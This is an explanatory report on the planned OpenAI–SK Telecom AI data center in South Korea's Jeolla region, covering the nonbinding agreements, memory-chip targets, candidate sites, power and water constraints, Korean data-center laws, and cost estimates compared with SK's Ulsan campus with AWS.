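# The OpenAI–SK Telecom AI data center planned for southwestern South Korea

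## What OpenAI and SK Telecom agreed in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, signed a memorandum in Seoul to cooperate on building an AI data center in the southwestern Jeolla area, the region around the city of Gwangju. OpenAI was still in talks with SK and Samsung on 10 November 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*, an article for the Korean news site Newsway. 김 (2026), in *알트먼 CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…스타게이트 협력 강화 '기대'*, reported for ZDNet Korea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met SK's leaders in Korea ten days earlier, and that the companies disclosed neither an investment sum nor a date for breaking ground.

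### The parties and the weight of a memorandum

An AI data center houses large numbers of GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, and the power and cooling equipment they need. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building such centers on a very large scale. OpenAI launched it in the United States in January 2025 with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Financial News' *Samsung and SK, Korea's Top Two Conglomerates, Become Twin Engines* (2025) put the planned American spending at $500 billion over four years. "Stargate Korea" refers to the data centers OpenAI plans in South Korea, one with SK and one with Samsung. OpenAI and SK gave no budget for it when they announced it.

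SK Telecom belongs to SK Group, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate. In October 2025, OpenAI dealt with two of the group's companies, SK Telecom on the data center and the chipmaker SK hynix on memory. A third, SK Hyper, has since become involved. SK Telecom set it up in July 2026 as a wholly owned subsidiary to secure sites, build substations and power lines, and find customers for AI data centers. SK Telecom's board approved 750 billion won for all of SK Hyper's work through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. At a press conference on 9 September 2026, Kim Kyoung-hoon, who heads OpenAI's Korean office, counted SK Hyper among the important partners. He also described Stargate Korea as part of the memoranda with Samsung and SK and admitted that it was taking longer than expected, according to 안 (2026), *삼성·SK와 짓는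 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement that the parties intend to cooperate. It normally doesn't oblige anyone to build, buy or pay, though some MOUs contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or on not negotiating with anyone else for a time. How binding an MOU is depends on its text, which OpenAI and SK Group did not publish with their announcements. They did not publish an expiry date either. A letter of intent (LOI) has much the same standing. It describes a planned purchase or supply before there is a contract.

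Korean reporters treated the October documents as provisional from the start. Despite its headline, Son's (2025) article *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Koree* called the government's agreement with OpenAI "nonbinding" and the data center agreements "tentative". Nothing in the two companies' announcements would prevent either from withdrawing.

### What each document covers

OpenAI signed several documents on the same day, and press accounts often conflate them. Only one directly concerns the southwestern data center.

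Under the MOU between OpenAI and SK Telecom, the companies would collaborate on building the center, jointly develop new computing and data center technology, and explore AI services for consumers and businesses (SK Group, 2025). The joint development includes trial operation of the new technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Forms Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI*. Everything needed to turn the collaboration on the center into a construction project remained undecided.

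SK hynix signed a letter of intent to supply high-bandwidth memory for Stargate data centers worldwide. The two sides left volumes and arrangements to later talks. The letter has no particular connection with Jeolla. SK hynix could supply all the memory OpenAI wants even if no data center is built there, and neither company described one deal as a condition of the other.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy, signed its own MOU with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described its purpose as evaluating opportunities for data centers outside the Seoul metropolitan area. The ministry listed broader aims: balanced regional development, AI in the public sector, training, support for startups, and help for Korean firms that want to take part in Stargate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and OpenAI Sign MOU*. Neither description mentions money,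 land or permits. Talks followed on 23 October, when the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, met OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to discuss data centers and the next steps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Has Strong Potential to Become an AI Hub*.

The Samsung companies signed a separate LOI, which covers both memory and data centers and belongs to the other half of Stargate Korea.

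### Different words for the same data center

OpenAI used the most cautious wording. It announced a partnership with SK Telecom "to explore building an AI data center in Korea", which leaves open whether one will be built, and did not name the southwest in that sentence. SK Group presented construction as settled, describing an agreement "to collaborate on building the AI Data Center in the southwest region". Its opening summary extended the collaboration to development, construction and operation.

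Others described the plan in firmer terms than OpenAI had. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Forms 'Stargate' Alliance with Samsung and SK*, in its account of OpenAI's post, described a partnership with SK Telecom "to establish" a data center and omitted any mention of exploring. South Jeolla Province went further on 2 October. *Jeollanam-do Welcomes Joint Establishment of OpenAI-SK Data Center*, also in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the province welcomed the news that OpenAI and SK would jointly establish a data center dedicated to OpenAI there, and that Governor Kim Young-rok called the decision "the most remarkable achievement in the thousand-year history of Jeolla Province".

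A month later the governor spoke more cautiously. On 3 November 2025 he met SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, for the first time since the signing, at an SK conference in Seoul. He thanked SK for "considering" the data center, and Chey's side answered that it would "actively review the details in consultation with OpenAI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Governor Kim Youngrok and SK Chairman Chey Taewon Discuss Direction* (2025). At the conference that day, SK Telecom presented the southwest as one of three regions where it had secured a data center hub, along with Gasan in Seoul and Ulsan, where it was already building with Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its announcement, SK Telecom (2025) cited only the October MOU to support the claim about the southwest.

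OpenAI's version is the safest guide to what the parties agreed. OpenAI signed the memorandum and had as much reason as anyone to make the news sound big, so it probably did not understate the agreement. The province was not a party to the memorandum, so its statement is better evidence of its own hopes than of what the companies had promised.

### What the published terms leave out

The two companies' announcements don't specify a site, size, owner, financing or dates. The only size figure that week, 20 megawatts, came from Kim Yong-beom, a presidential aide. Son's report of Kim's briefing also lists SK hynix as OpenAI's partner in South Jeolla, but OpenAI and SK both say the partner is SK Telecom.

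Ownership is the most important of these gaps because it largely determines the others. SK Telecom could build and own the center and rent the space to OpenAI, in which case SK would borrow the money and bear the loss if OpenAI left. The two could also set up a joint company and share the debt and any loss. Several Korean reports called the center "dedicated" to OpenAI, which would make OpenAI its only customer and leave the owner heavily dependent on OpenAI's plans. Neither SK Group's English announcement nor OpenAI's describes the center that way.

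SK Group mentioned GPUs, usually the most expensive part of an AI data center, once, in the passage on memory, where it promised that SK hynix would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy". That suggests OpenAI would obtain its own processors in general, but it doesn't establish who would buy them for this building. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* included a statement that OpenAI would use GPUs located in Korea. That doesn't identify the buyer either, which could be a landlord, a tenant or a cloud company.

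### The figure of 900,000 wafers a month

The largest number in the October announcements concerns memory chips. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Manufacturers make many chips on each silicon disc, called a wafer, and measure their output by the number of wafers they start in a month.

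SK Group announced that SK hynix would set up production capable of meeting OpenAI's demand for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which it described as more than double the industry's HBM capacity at the time. Jie (2025) reported in *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project* that Samsung gave the same figure for OpenAI's expected demand. OpenAI presented the figure as a combined target for Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, so adding the two companies' figures would count the same wafers twice.

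The quantity, 10.8 million wafers a year or 900,000 a month, is very large even for the two companies together. Financial News compared it with an estimate by the research firm Omdia that SK hynix was making about 400,000 DRAM wafers of all kinds a month. Chey told President Lee Jae-myung that it was as if Altman were asking a single company to handle half of the world's memory chip supply.

None of this amounts to an order, which would fix a quantity, a price and a delivery date and require the buyer to pay. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and SK hynix and OpenAI still had to negotiate the volumes. In November 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the figure as a production target and "not a binding order".

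The distinction has since become more important because memory is now scarce. Samsung said in late October 2026 that it had sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix said its production through 2029 was effectively committed, counting firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. A letter of intent without volumes does not guarantee OpenAI any of that supply, but it does give OpenAI a strong reason to stay on good terms with SK, whatever happens to the data center.

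### Samsung's half of Stargate Korea

Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS, Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries signed the LOI with OpenAI. According to Samsung (2025), Samsung Electronics would supply memory, and Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, would work on the design, construction and operation of data centers and on AI services for businesses. Samsung C&T, which does construction, and Samsung Heavy Industries, which builds ships, would study data centers that float at sea, where cooling is easier.

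The floating data centers are separate from the Korean one, and Financial News expected them to be overseas. OpenAI wrote only that it and three of the Samsung companies would "assess opportunities" for capacity inside South Korea, which is no firmer than its wording on SK Telecom.

In October 2025, presidential aide Kim Yong-beom named Pohang, an industrial port on the southeastern coast in North Gyeongsang Province, as the site for Samsung's Korean data center. Thirteen months later, Pohang was still the focus of the plan in ZDNet Korea's account, in which Kim paired it with a leading candidate site for the SK center in Jangseong County, on the edge of Gwangju. Samsung's part of the plan had not visibly progressed beyond the letter of intent (LOI) either. When remarks by OpenAI's Korea head in 2026 prompted talk of wider cooperation with Samsung, OpenAI Korea pointed to the existing relationship,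 including the LOI, and said it had "nothing new to announce", according to a news story on Euronext's site.

### Why each side wanted a deal

OpenAI needed memory chips, and two of the world's main suppliers are based in South Korea. It also wanted more computing capacity, and Altman praised the country's engineers, infrastructure and government support. South Korea was also a market for its products. ChatGPT had more than 20 million monthly users there by August 2025, Son reported, and Samsung and SK agreed to look at using OpenAI's business products in their own operations. By September 2026, 안 reported, OpenAI was also talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about running its models inside the country for Korean users. It could use a local data center for that, though not necessarily this one.

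The deal appealed to SK Telecom because it wants to start a business designing, building and running AI data centers for others in South Korea and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI would be its second famous American partner after AWS. SK also spoke of an "AI belt" joining the southwest to Ulsan in the southeast. SK Telecom has since signed an agreement with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, as 김 reported for Newsway. Samsung gave a more patriotic reason, saying it wanted to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

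The government shares that ambition. President Lee's administration also wants growth outside the Seoul area, where much of South Korea's economy is concentrated. South Jeolla wanted some of that growth and had been using its renewable energy to court high-tech industry since 2019. According to Kim Yong-beom, the administration persuaded OpenAI to put its data centers in outlying regions.

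## Choosing a site, and what government has offered

Since the signing, Korean reporters have named two candidate sites for the data center. Solaseado is a planned town and data-center park on reclaimed land in Haenam County, near the southwestern tip of the Korean peninsula. High-tech District 3 is a research and industrial zone on the edge of Gwangju, partly in Jangseong County. As of November 2026, OpenAI and SK had not announced either site.

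### What a site has to supply

An AI data center needs a grid connection that can carry its full load at any hour, and a substation to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the building can use. In South Korea, large new users may have to pass a grid impact assessment, in which the authorities judge whether the network can take the extra demand. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so many designs need cooling water. The developer also needs land, permits and staff willing to live nearby.

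The amount of each depends on the size of the building. South Jeolla Province's AI plans for 2026 kept the capacity at the 20 megawatts (MW) mentioned in October 2025, according to Smart City Korea (2026). That is small for an AI data center, which weakens some of the arguments for Solaseado.

### The two candidates compared

Solaseado's most obvious advantage is land. The site is large and inexpensive, which keeps fixed costs down, according to Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI-SK Joint Data Center'... Will Haenam or Jangseong Emerge as the Winner?* But a 20 MW data center needs little land. The National AI Computing Center, a public-private data center under construction at Solaseado, will have 80 MW on 48,996 square metres (한, 2026, *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*). At the same density, 20 MW would need about 1.2 hectares, which Jangseong can probably find. A county official told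 the Asia Business Daily that Jangseong had a "vast land area" and had been buying land and freeing some of it from greenbelt restrictions.

Cheap land would matter more if OpenAI wanted room to expand, which it might. According to 안, Kim Kyoung-hoon of OpenAI Korea said in September 2026 that the data center needed now differs somewhat from the one the companies had in mind a year earlier. Kim didn't say whether it was bigger.

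The case for Solaseado is also stronger on water. Asia Business Daily said the site has plentiful cooling water and made no similar claim about Jangseong. How much this matters depends on the cooling system, which OpenAI and SK have not described.

Haenam County recently handled the permits for the National AI Computing Center within a month, 한 reported. Jangseong has been slower. In June 2023 South Jeolla signed an investment agreement for a cloud data center in Nam-myeon, one of the two townships that High-tech District 3 straddles. Smart City Korea's *The first case of the government's local decentralization policy* (2023) presented it as the first result of the national policy of moving data centers out of the capital area. Construction of the province's first data center, in Jangseong, began in December 2025. If these are the same project, as the descriptions suggest, work started two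 and a half years after the agreement. The comparison is a little unfair to Jangseong, because Haenam's month covers only the permits, and the national government badly wanted that project.

Jangseong has the advantage in attracting staff. It is next to a large city and closer to Seoul, and Asia Business Daily judged that employees would find it easier to settle there. The town of Solaseado is still being built. A data center doesn't need many permanent workers, but it needs technicians who can reach it quickly when something fails, and some of them will have families.

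The grid is the hardest factor to judge and may well be decisive. The Asia Business Daily's comparison gives no figure for spare capacity at either site. 한 listed Solaseado's power network and water among the reasons the National AI Computing Center could start so quickly. But according to *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026), the company building the center still has to secure power and water infrastructure. In Jangseong, another developer was seeking approval in early 2026 for a 200 MW data center, ten times the size of OpenAI's, and the two might compete for the same power lines.

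For a 20 MW building, Jangseong looks like the better choice unless its grid connection turns out to be worse. Being near a city helps at any size, while the price of land matters much less for a small building. At several hundred megawatts, Solaseado could easily be the better choice.

### Why the solar plant does not replace the grid

Solaseado's best-known asset is a 98 MW solar plant. Its capacity is almost five times the data center's expected load, but the panels reach that output only in strong sun and produce much less on average.

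Asia Business Daily's *Higher Efficiency Than Other Regions Due to Abundant Sunlight* put Solaseado's average generation time at more than four hours. Read as a daily average, this means that the panels produce as much in 24 hours as they would by running at full power for about four. Four hours out of 24 gives a capacity factor, the ratio of average output to maximum output, of about 17%:

98 MW × (4 ÷ 24) ≈ 16.3 MW

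A constant load of 20 MW would exceed the panels' average output by 3.7 MW. Over a year, the shortfall would be about 32 gigawatt-hours, or 18% of the data center's electricity use. The panels would have to average the equivalent of 4.9 hours a day at full output to close it. If the 20 MW covers only the computers, cooling would increase the shortfall.

The timing of the solar plant's output is a bigger problem than its average output. At noon on a clear day the plant could produce far more than the data center needs, but at night it produces nothing. Supplying 20 MW through a 14-hour winter night would take 280 megawatt-hours from batteries, and a few cloudy days would leave too little sun to recharge them. So the data center would need a grid connection for its full load even with the solar plant next door.

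The solar plant could still be useful to OpenAI. Many large companies have promised to match their electricity use with renewable power, and a nearby solar plant makes that easier. But companies can often buy renewable power by contract from a plant elsewhere, so this is a weaker reason to choose Haenam than one might expect from the plant's 98 MW capacity.

### How the choice has shifted

On 22 December 2025 South Jeolla's governor, Kim Young-rok, met Jeong Seok-geun, head of SK's AI CIC, which brings together the group's AI organizations. They discussed infrastructure and administrative support, and agreed to finish negotiations quickly through regular working-level talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jeonnam Province and SK Group Lay Blueprint for Global AI Data Center* (2025). The article named Solaseado as one of the candidate sites but reported no decision.

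On 4 March 2026 the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that SK was leaning towards High-tech District 3. Several people at SK and in the industry told the paper that SK had proposed this and at least one other site to OpenAI and was waiting for OpenAI's opinion. The paper said SK preferred District 3 because it had the location and infrastructure for a large data center, local government was eager, and the National AI Computing Center was going to Solaseado.

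Six weeks later, the choice looked more open. On 17 April, Asia Business Daily, citing the province and Jangseong County, reported that SK was considering both sites and still discussing them internally. The province said the company should make the final decision.

These reports conflict less than they seem to, since SK could have preferred Jangseong while keeping Haenam on the list. They do disagree about who was causing the delay. The Electronic Times reported that SK was waiting for OpenAI, while the county thought SK was still deciding. I would give more weight to the Electronic Times here, because its sources included people at SK, while the province had good reason not to disappoint either county.

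Both newspapers mention the National AI Computing Center, for which Samsung SDS's consortium became the preferred bidder in October 2025, the same month that OpenAI and SK signed their memorandum. Asia Business Daily reported speculation that OpenAI's data center would go near Gwangju because Haenam was getting the National AI Computing Center. Neither newspaper explained why the location of one project would affect the other. The most likely motive is to spread the projects across counties, though a developer might also prefer not to compete for power with an 80 MW data center nearby.

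Later reports have not settled where the data center will be built. Kim Kyoung-hoon named no site in September 2026. ZDNet Korea's report on Altman's visit that autumn still named Jangseong as the leading candidate. A Newsway article on 10 November said the thing to watch was whether all the foreign companies' Korean projects would break ground, given the power and permits they need.

### What local government has promised

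On 2 October 2025, the day after the signing, South Jeolla promised better transport, housing and healthcare, and an international school for the families of foreign specialists, according to The Asia Business Daily. In December Governor Kim also offered on-the-spot help with electricity, site selection and permits, and proposed a joint body of the province, the central government and SK. By April 2026 the province was planning to provide substations and residential complexes to suit the company's requirements.

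The substation is the most valuable of these offers because the data center cannot run without one. But the reports of these promises give no budget or completion date, and the province could hardly have started on a substation before SK chose a site. South Jeolla, which made the promises, merged with Gwangju in 2026 to form Jeonnam-Gwangju Special City, so a different leader, Mayor Min Hyung-bae, would now have to honour them.

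On 28 October 2026 the special city, Haenam and other local governments signed an agreement with the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment to make renewable power projects easier to build. They plan to relax the rules on how far solar panels must be from homes and roads, and to simplify permits. The ministry will handle legislation and financial support, the city will handle large grid connections, and the counties will handle local ordinances and permits, according to 한 (2026), in *해남군, ‘RE100 산업생태계 규제혁신’ 맞손… 솔라시도 AI데이터센터 탄력*. The agreement helps Solaseado more than it helps OpenAI's project.

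The government has given firmer support to the National AI Computing Center. In June 2026 it set up a joint company with a state-backed growth fund and the Samsung SDS consortium, which includes the special city, to build and run the center. The project has a budget of 2.4065 trillion won, and construction started on 3 August. The OpenAI–SK project has no known budget or joint company with the government, and its construction is not known to have started.

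### National programmes and laws

The government's plans go well beyond the science ministry's memorandum with OpenAI. On 29 June 2026 it announced 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers outside the capital area by 2029, with SK responsible for 5 GW, the energy group GS for 2.4 GW and the internet company Naver for 1 GW. The companies and outside investors would cover the cost of about 550 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*, so the figure is a target for private spending rather than a government subsidy.

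The first regional hubs the government named were Ulsan, Donghae and Sejong, all outside the southwest, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동…인프라 생태계 전방위 육성*. A few days later SK said it would build at least 2 GW in the southeast, starting in Ulsan, according to Yun (2026), in *SK to Invest 140 Trillion Won in Yeongnam*. BTW Media (2026) wrote that SK's programme also includes projects in Jeolla, but did not name OpenAI's. At 20 MW, OpenAI's project would be 0.4% of SK's planned 5 GW.

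Changes in the law could help the project more. The National Assembly passed a special act on AI data centers in May 2026, and the government promulgated it on 9 June. The act makes the Ministry of Science and ICT the single point of contact for permits and adds a time-out rule to limit delays. It also exempts AI data centers up to a certain size outside the capital area from the grid impact assessment, according to 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…“AI 3강 도약*. A 20 MW center would seem a likely candidate, but that depends on the size limit and the implementing rules.

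The ministry was still drafting those rules in September. Two articles published on 14 September disagreed about whether the act was already in force. 최 (2026), in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*, said it was, while an editorial, 전자신문's *[사설] AIDC특별법, 시행령 보강 필수다* (2026), said it was about to take effect. 최 also found that the draft had no rule to stop developers from obtaining permits and then holding them without building. Data centers accounted for 93% of the power capacity in applications for grid assessments, so a speculative project could hold a good location that a serious one needs.

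In November the government increased the regions' advantage over Seoul as a location for data centers. It raised the pass mark for those in the capital area from 70 to 75 points, and the industry objected that other kinds of business did not face the stricter standard, according to 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*. Five days later it introduced a fast track for assessing large AI data centers. Projects in special AI data-center zones will also skip the non-technical part of the assessment, according to 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026).

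김 (2026) reported in the Newspim article *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…‘3대 메가’ 전력수요 대응* that on 20 August the National Assembly allowed private companies to build transmission lines, which had been reserved for the state utility KEPCO. That could help SK Hyper with its own grid work. 김 also reported that the climate ministry plans to expand the grid ahead of demand and introduce electricity prices that vary by region. Lower prices near power plants would favour Jeolla.

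### The case for the southwest, and the doubts

Jeolla has plenty of renewable power, and building there would spread some of the AI boom beyond Seoul. Yoo Hoi-jun, an electrical engineer at the research university KAIST, argued that chip plants in the capital region compete with millions of residents for electricity, and that politicians will side with the residents in a shortage (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*). His argument also applies to data centers.

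The doubts about the grid concern peak demand. At a forum in July 2026, the economist Park Joo-heon, a former head of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, estimated that the planned chip plants and AI data centers would raise peak demand in Honam (the Jeolla area) from 11.8 GW to 19.1 GW. Effective supply capacity is about 14.2 GW, and it would fall if two ageing reactors at the Hanbit nuclear plant had to shut down. 권 (2026) reported the estimate in *삼성·SK 800조 호남 반도체…"호남은 AI 데이터센터가 적합*. Opposition lawmakers critical of the chip plan hosted the forum, and the estimate assumes that everything planned gets built. Even so, a region that generates more electricity than it uses over a year can still run short on a winter evening.

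OpenAI's 20 MW would be less than 0.3% of that 7.3 GW increase. The data center would hardly strain the region by itself, but it might have to wait for grid reinforcements needed because of much larger projects.

Water raises a similar problem of scale. At the same forum, the environmental engineer Park Joon-hong asked the government to recheck whether its plan to supply chip plants with 650,000 tonnes of water a day would work in droughts like that of 2022–2023. By comparison, a Google data center planned in Uruguay, which met fierce local opposition during a drought, needed 7,600 tonnes a day, according to 손 (2026), in *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* Another speaker, the economist Kim Hyun-sook, thought data centers suited Honam better than chip plants, partly because they need less ultrapure water.

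The workforce worries are also mostly about chips. The experts Lee interviewed doubted that experienced chip engineers would leave the Seoul area without higher pay, housing and good schools. A data center needs far fewer people, which makes hiring easier but weakens the case for regional development. Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and a state legislative report cited by 손 attributed 74,000 jobs to the industry there in 2021–2023, about 80% of them in construction. South Jeolla's housing and international school might attract a few specialists, but a 20 MW data center would not employ enough people to fill a new town.

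## The planned size and cost, compared with the SK–AWS campus in Ulsan

The southwestern data center would start at 20 MW and hold about 10,000 GPUs. The AI data center that SK Telecom is building with AWS in Ulsan will have about five times the power and six times the GPUs once its first phase is complete, and SK wants to expand it tenfold after that. The figures for the southwestern project come from officials and the press rather than from OpenAI or SK Telecom.

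### Twenty megawatts at each site

The best-known English account of the 20 MW figure is ambiguous. The Reuters article *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (Kim and Jin, 2026) describes two data centres "with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts", which could mean 20 MW each or 20 MW in total.

Korean sources suggest that the data centers in South Jeolla and Pohang, the site of Samsung's project, would each start with 20 MW. The Asia Business Daily gave that figure for each site in February 2026. South Jeolla's own plans, in Smart City Korea, also list 20 MW, and the province had no reason to include Pohang's capacity in that figure. Stargate Korea would therefore start with a total of 40 MW.

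"Initial" implies that the companies expect to expand, but no official or newspaper has given a size or date for a second phase. The 20 MW figure may be out of date because OpenAI's requirements had changed by September 2026.

The figure of 10,000 GPUs comes from Asia Business Daily, which in April 2026 compared it with the 60,000 planned for Ulsan. The newspaper didn't name its source or the GPU model.

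### The Ulsan campus

SK Telecom and SK Ecoplant, the group's construction company, broke ground in Ulsan on 29 August 2025, a month before the OpenAI memorandum. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had first proposed a collaboration to Amazon's chief executive in June 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*. The groundbreaking came 14 months and about 30 working-level meetings later.

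The Ulsan site covers 36,000 square metres, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan* (2025). It is in an industrial complex, on land that SK Telecom's subsidiary SK Broadband acquired from another SK company. AWS will install and run the servers under a 15-year contract, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap*.

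In September 2026 The Korea Herald's *SK Group chief visits AI data center under construction in Ulsan* (2026) put the cost at 7 trillion won and the opening in the second half of 2027. Only the first building is due to open then, and its 41 MW would be twice the size of OpenAI's project. SK plans to reach the full capacity of about 100 MW (103 MW in the more exact reports) and 60,000 GPUs in early 2029. About 900 people were working on the site in October 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 조정민 SKT 담당 "AI 데이터센터, 냉각부터 입지까지 총체적 변화*.

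The Ulsan campus will get most of its electricity from a nearby gas-fired plant owned by SK Multi Utility, another SK company. SK expects this to cost less than power from KEPCO, which will provide backup. SK Gas also plans to help cool the servers. Its liquefied natural gas arrives extremely cold and must be warmed before use, so the company can pipe some of that cold to the data center. SK has not announced anything similar for the southwest.

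In July 2026 SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, said the next phase would add 900 MW to the first 100 MW, for a total of 1 GW, according to 서 (2026), in *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축…140조원 투자*. Chey told reporters in September that "Ulsan has almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that he expected an announcement soon. Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*, took him to mean the planned expansion, which matches Jung's figure. SK had not built any of the 900 MW; Chey was describing progress in talks with technology companies, and he didn't name the customers.

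SK wanted this growth from the start. "If it were only 100MW, we would not have come to Ulsan," SK Broadband's Jo Jungmin told Asia Business Daily. By that standard, the 20 MW data center in Jeolla makes more sense to SK as a first step, or as a way to win OpenAI as a customer, than as a business in itself.

### How far each project is settled

SK Telecom is developing both projects, but they are separate. It counts Ulsan and the southwest as different hubs, and in June 2026 Digital Today described two facilities, one with AWS and one with OpenAI. Nothing published by SK or OpenAI suggests the facilities would share a building or a power supply. SK is looking for more customers in Ulsan, and OpenAI could in principle become one, but neither company has announced that.

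| | Southwest, with OpenAI | Ulsan, with AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | OpenAI intended, but no contract announced | AWS, for 15 years |
| Site | Two reported candidates, no announced choice | Land acquired |
| Power | No announced source | SK's gas-fired plant, with KEPCO as backup |
| Financing | No published budget | About 7 trillion won |
| Construction | Not known to have started by November 2026 | Under way since August 2025 |

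The AWS contract is probably the most important difference. It lets a lender count on 15 years of income from a customer with Amazon's resources, whereas a memorandum with OpenAI guarantees no income.

Ownership of the southwestern data center is also less clear. According to Kim and Jin, the South Korean government said in October 2025 that OpenAI planned joint ventures with its Korean partners, but OpenAI and SK didn't mention one when they announced the memorandum. In February 2026 SK Telecom told Reuters only that it was in talks with OpenAI.

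### Whether 10,000 GPUs fit in 20 MW

The Ulsan figures offer a rough check on the two numbers for the OpenAI site:

100 MW ÷ 60,000 GPUs ≈ 1.7 kW per GPU

10,000 GPUs × 1.7 kW ≈ 17 MW

The figure of 1.7 kW per GPU includes a share of the other processors, the memory and the network equipment. If the 100 MW is the supply for the whole site, the figure also includes a share of the cooling. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would need about 17 MW, leaving about 3 MW spare.

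Newer GPUs would use up that margin. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced that Naver's data center in Sejong would grow to 200 MW for roughly 100,000 GPUs on its Vera Rubin platform. That is about 2 kW per GPU, so 10,000 GPUs would need about 20 MW. If OpenAI waits for a later generation that draws more power, the building will hold fewer GPUs, although each should do more work.

The two figures are consistent, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because someone may have calculated the number of GPUs from the power figure.

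The choice of GPU also affects the building. According to 서, an SK Telecom manager said in October 2026 that air cooling reaches its limit at about 50 kW, presumably per rack (the frame that holds a stack of servers), and that AI data centers were therefore moving to liquid cooling. Liquid cooling needs pipes, and the heavier servers need stronger floors. SK Telecom would find it hard to finish a design before it knew roughly what hardware OpenAI wanted to install.

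### What 20 MW might cost

In July 2026 SK Telecom (2026) estimated that a typical 1 GW AI data center might cost about 70 trillion won. Scaled down in proportion, the OpenAI site would cost:

0.02 GW × 70 trillion won per GW = 1.4 trillion won

That is about a billion dollars. SK Telecom attributed the high cost to computing equipment and rising memory prices, so the estimate evidently includes the GPUs and servers as well as the building. The company gave no breakdown, and it is unclear whether the figure includes land or new transmission lines.

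Ulsan's budget of 7 trillion won for 100 MW works out to exactly the same cost per megawatt. The match may not be independent confirmation, because SK may have derived one figure from the other. Scaling by GPU count gives a slightly lower result of 1.2 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, based on Ulsan's budget of about 117 million won per GPU.

The National AI Computing Center at Solaseado is much cheaper for its size. Its budget is 2.4065 trillion won for 80 MW, or about 30 billion won per megawatt, less than half SK Telecom's rate. At that price, a 20 MW center would cost only 0.6 trillion won. The most likely explanation is that the budget doesn't cover enough GPUs to fill the building. The science ministry aims to have 15,000 GPUs there by 2028, which would need only 25 to 30 MW at the power-per-GPU rates above.

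A reasonable guess for the cost of a 20 MW center full of GPUs is therefore about 1.2 to 1.4 trillion won. That could be too low, because a small site spreads the cost of its substation and other fixed equipment over fewer megawatts. SK Telecom could pay far less if OpenAI or another company bought the GPUs. Whoever buys them will also have to replace them, and Digital Today listed replacement and depreciation among the burdens of SK's larger plans, because new models come out so quickly.

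### What OpenAI could do with it

20 MW is tiny by OpenAI's standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026), the company plans a 3.2 GW data center near Savannah, 160 times as large, with power arriving in phases from 2028 to 2032. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a contract for about 8 GW in Ohio, about 400 times as large. OpenAI is unlikely to choose the Korean site to train its most advanced models, because it can do so at far larger sites in the United States.

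The site would be more useful for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests, than for training. In an interview reported by 서 (2026) in *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임*, Jeong Seok-geun, who heads both SK Telecom's AI business and SK Hyper, called inference the biggest reason for building AI data centers. Inference is easier to divide among separate sites than training a very large model. A Korean site could also serve companies and public bodies that want their data to stay in the country.

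OpenAI could also use 10,000 GPUs to adapt existing models to Korean customers' needs or to train smaller ones. OpenAI and SK Telecom could use the site to test the data center technology they agreed to develop together, and 10,000 GPUs is more than enough for that.

### The 15 GW plan and the southwest's share

On 5 July 2026 SK Telecom announced that it would pursue up to 15 GW of AI data centers in South Korea. It aims to reach that capacity by 2035, with a first phase of 5 GW opening in stages from 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom plans 15GW AI data center buildout across Korea by 2035*. The company intends to adjust the pace to demand and financing, so it may build less than 15 GW.

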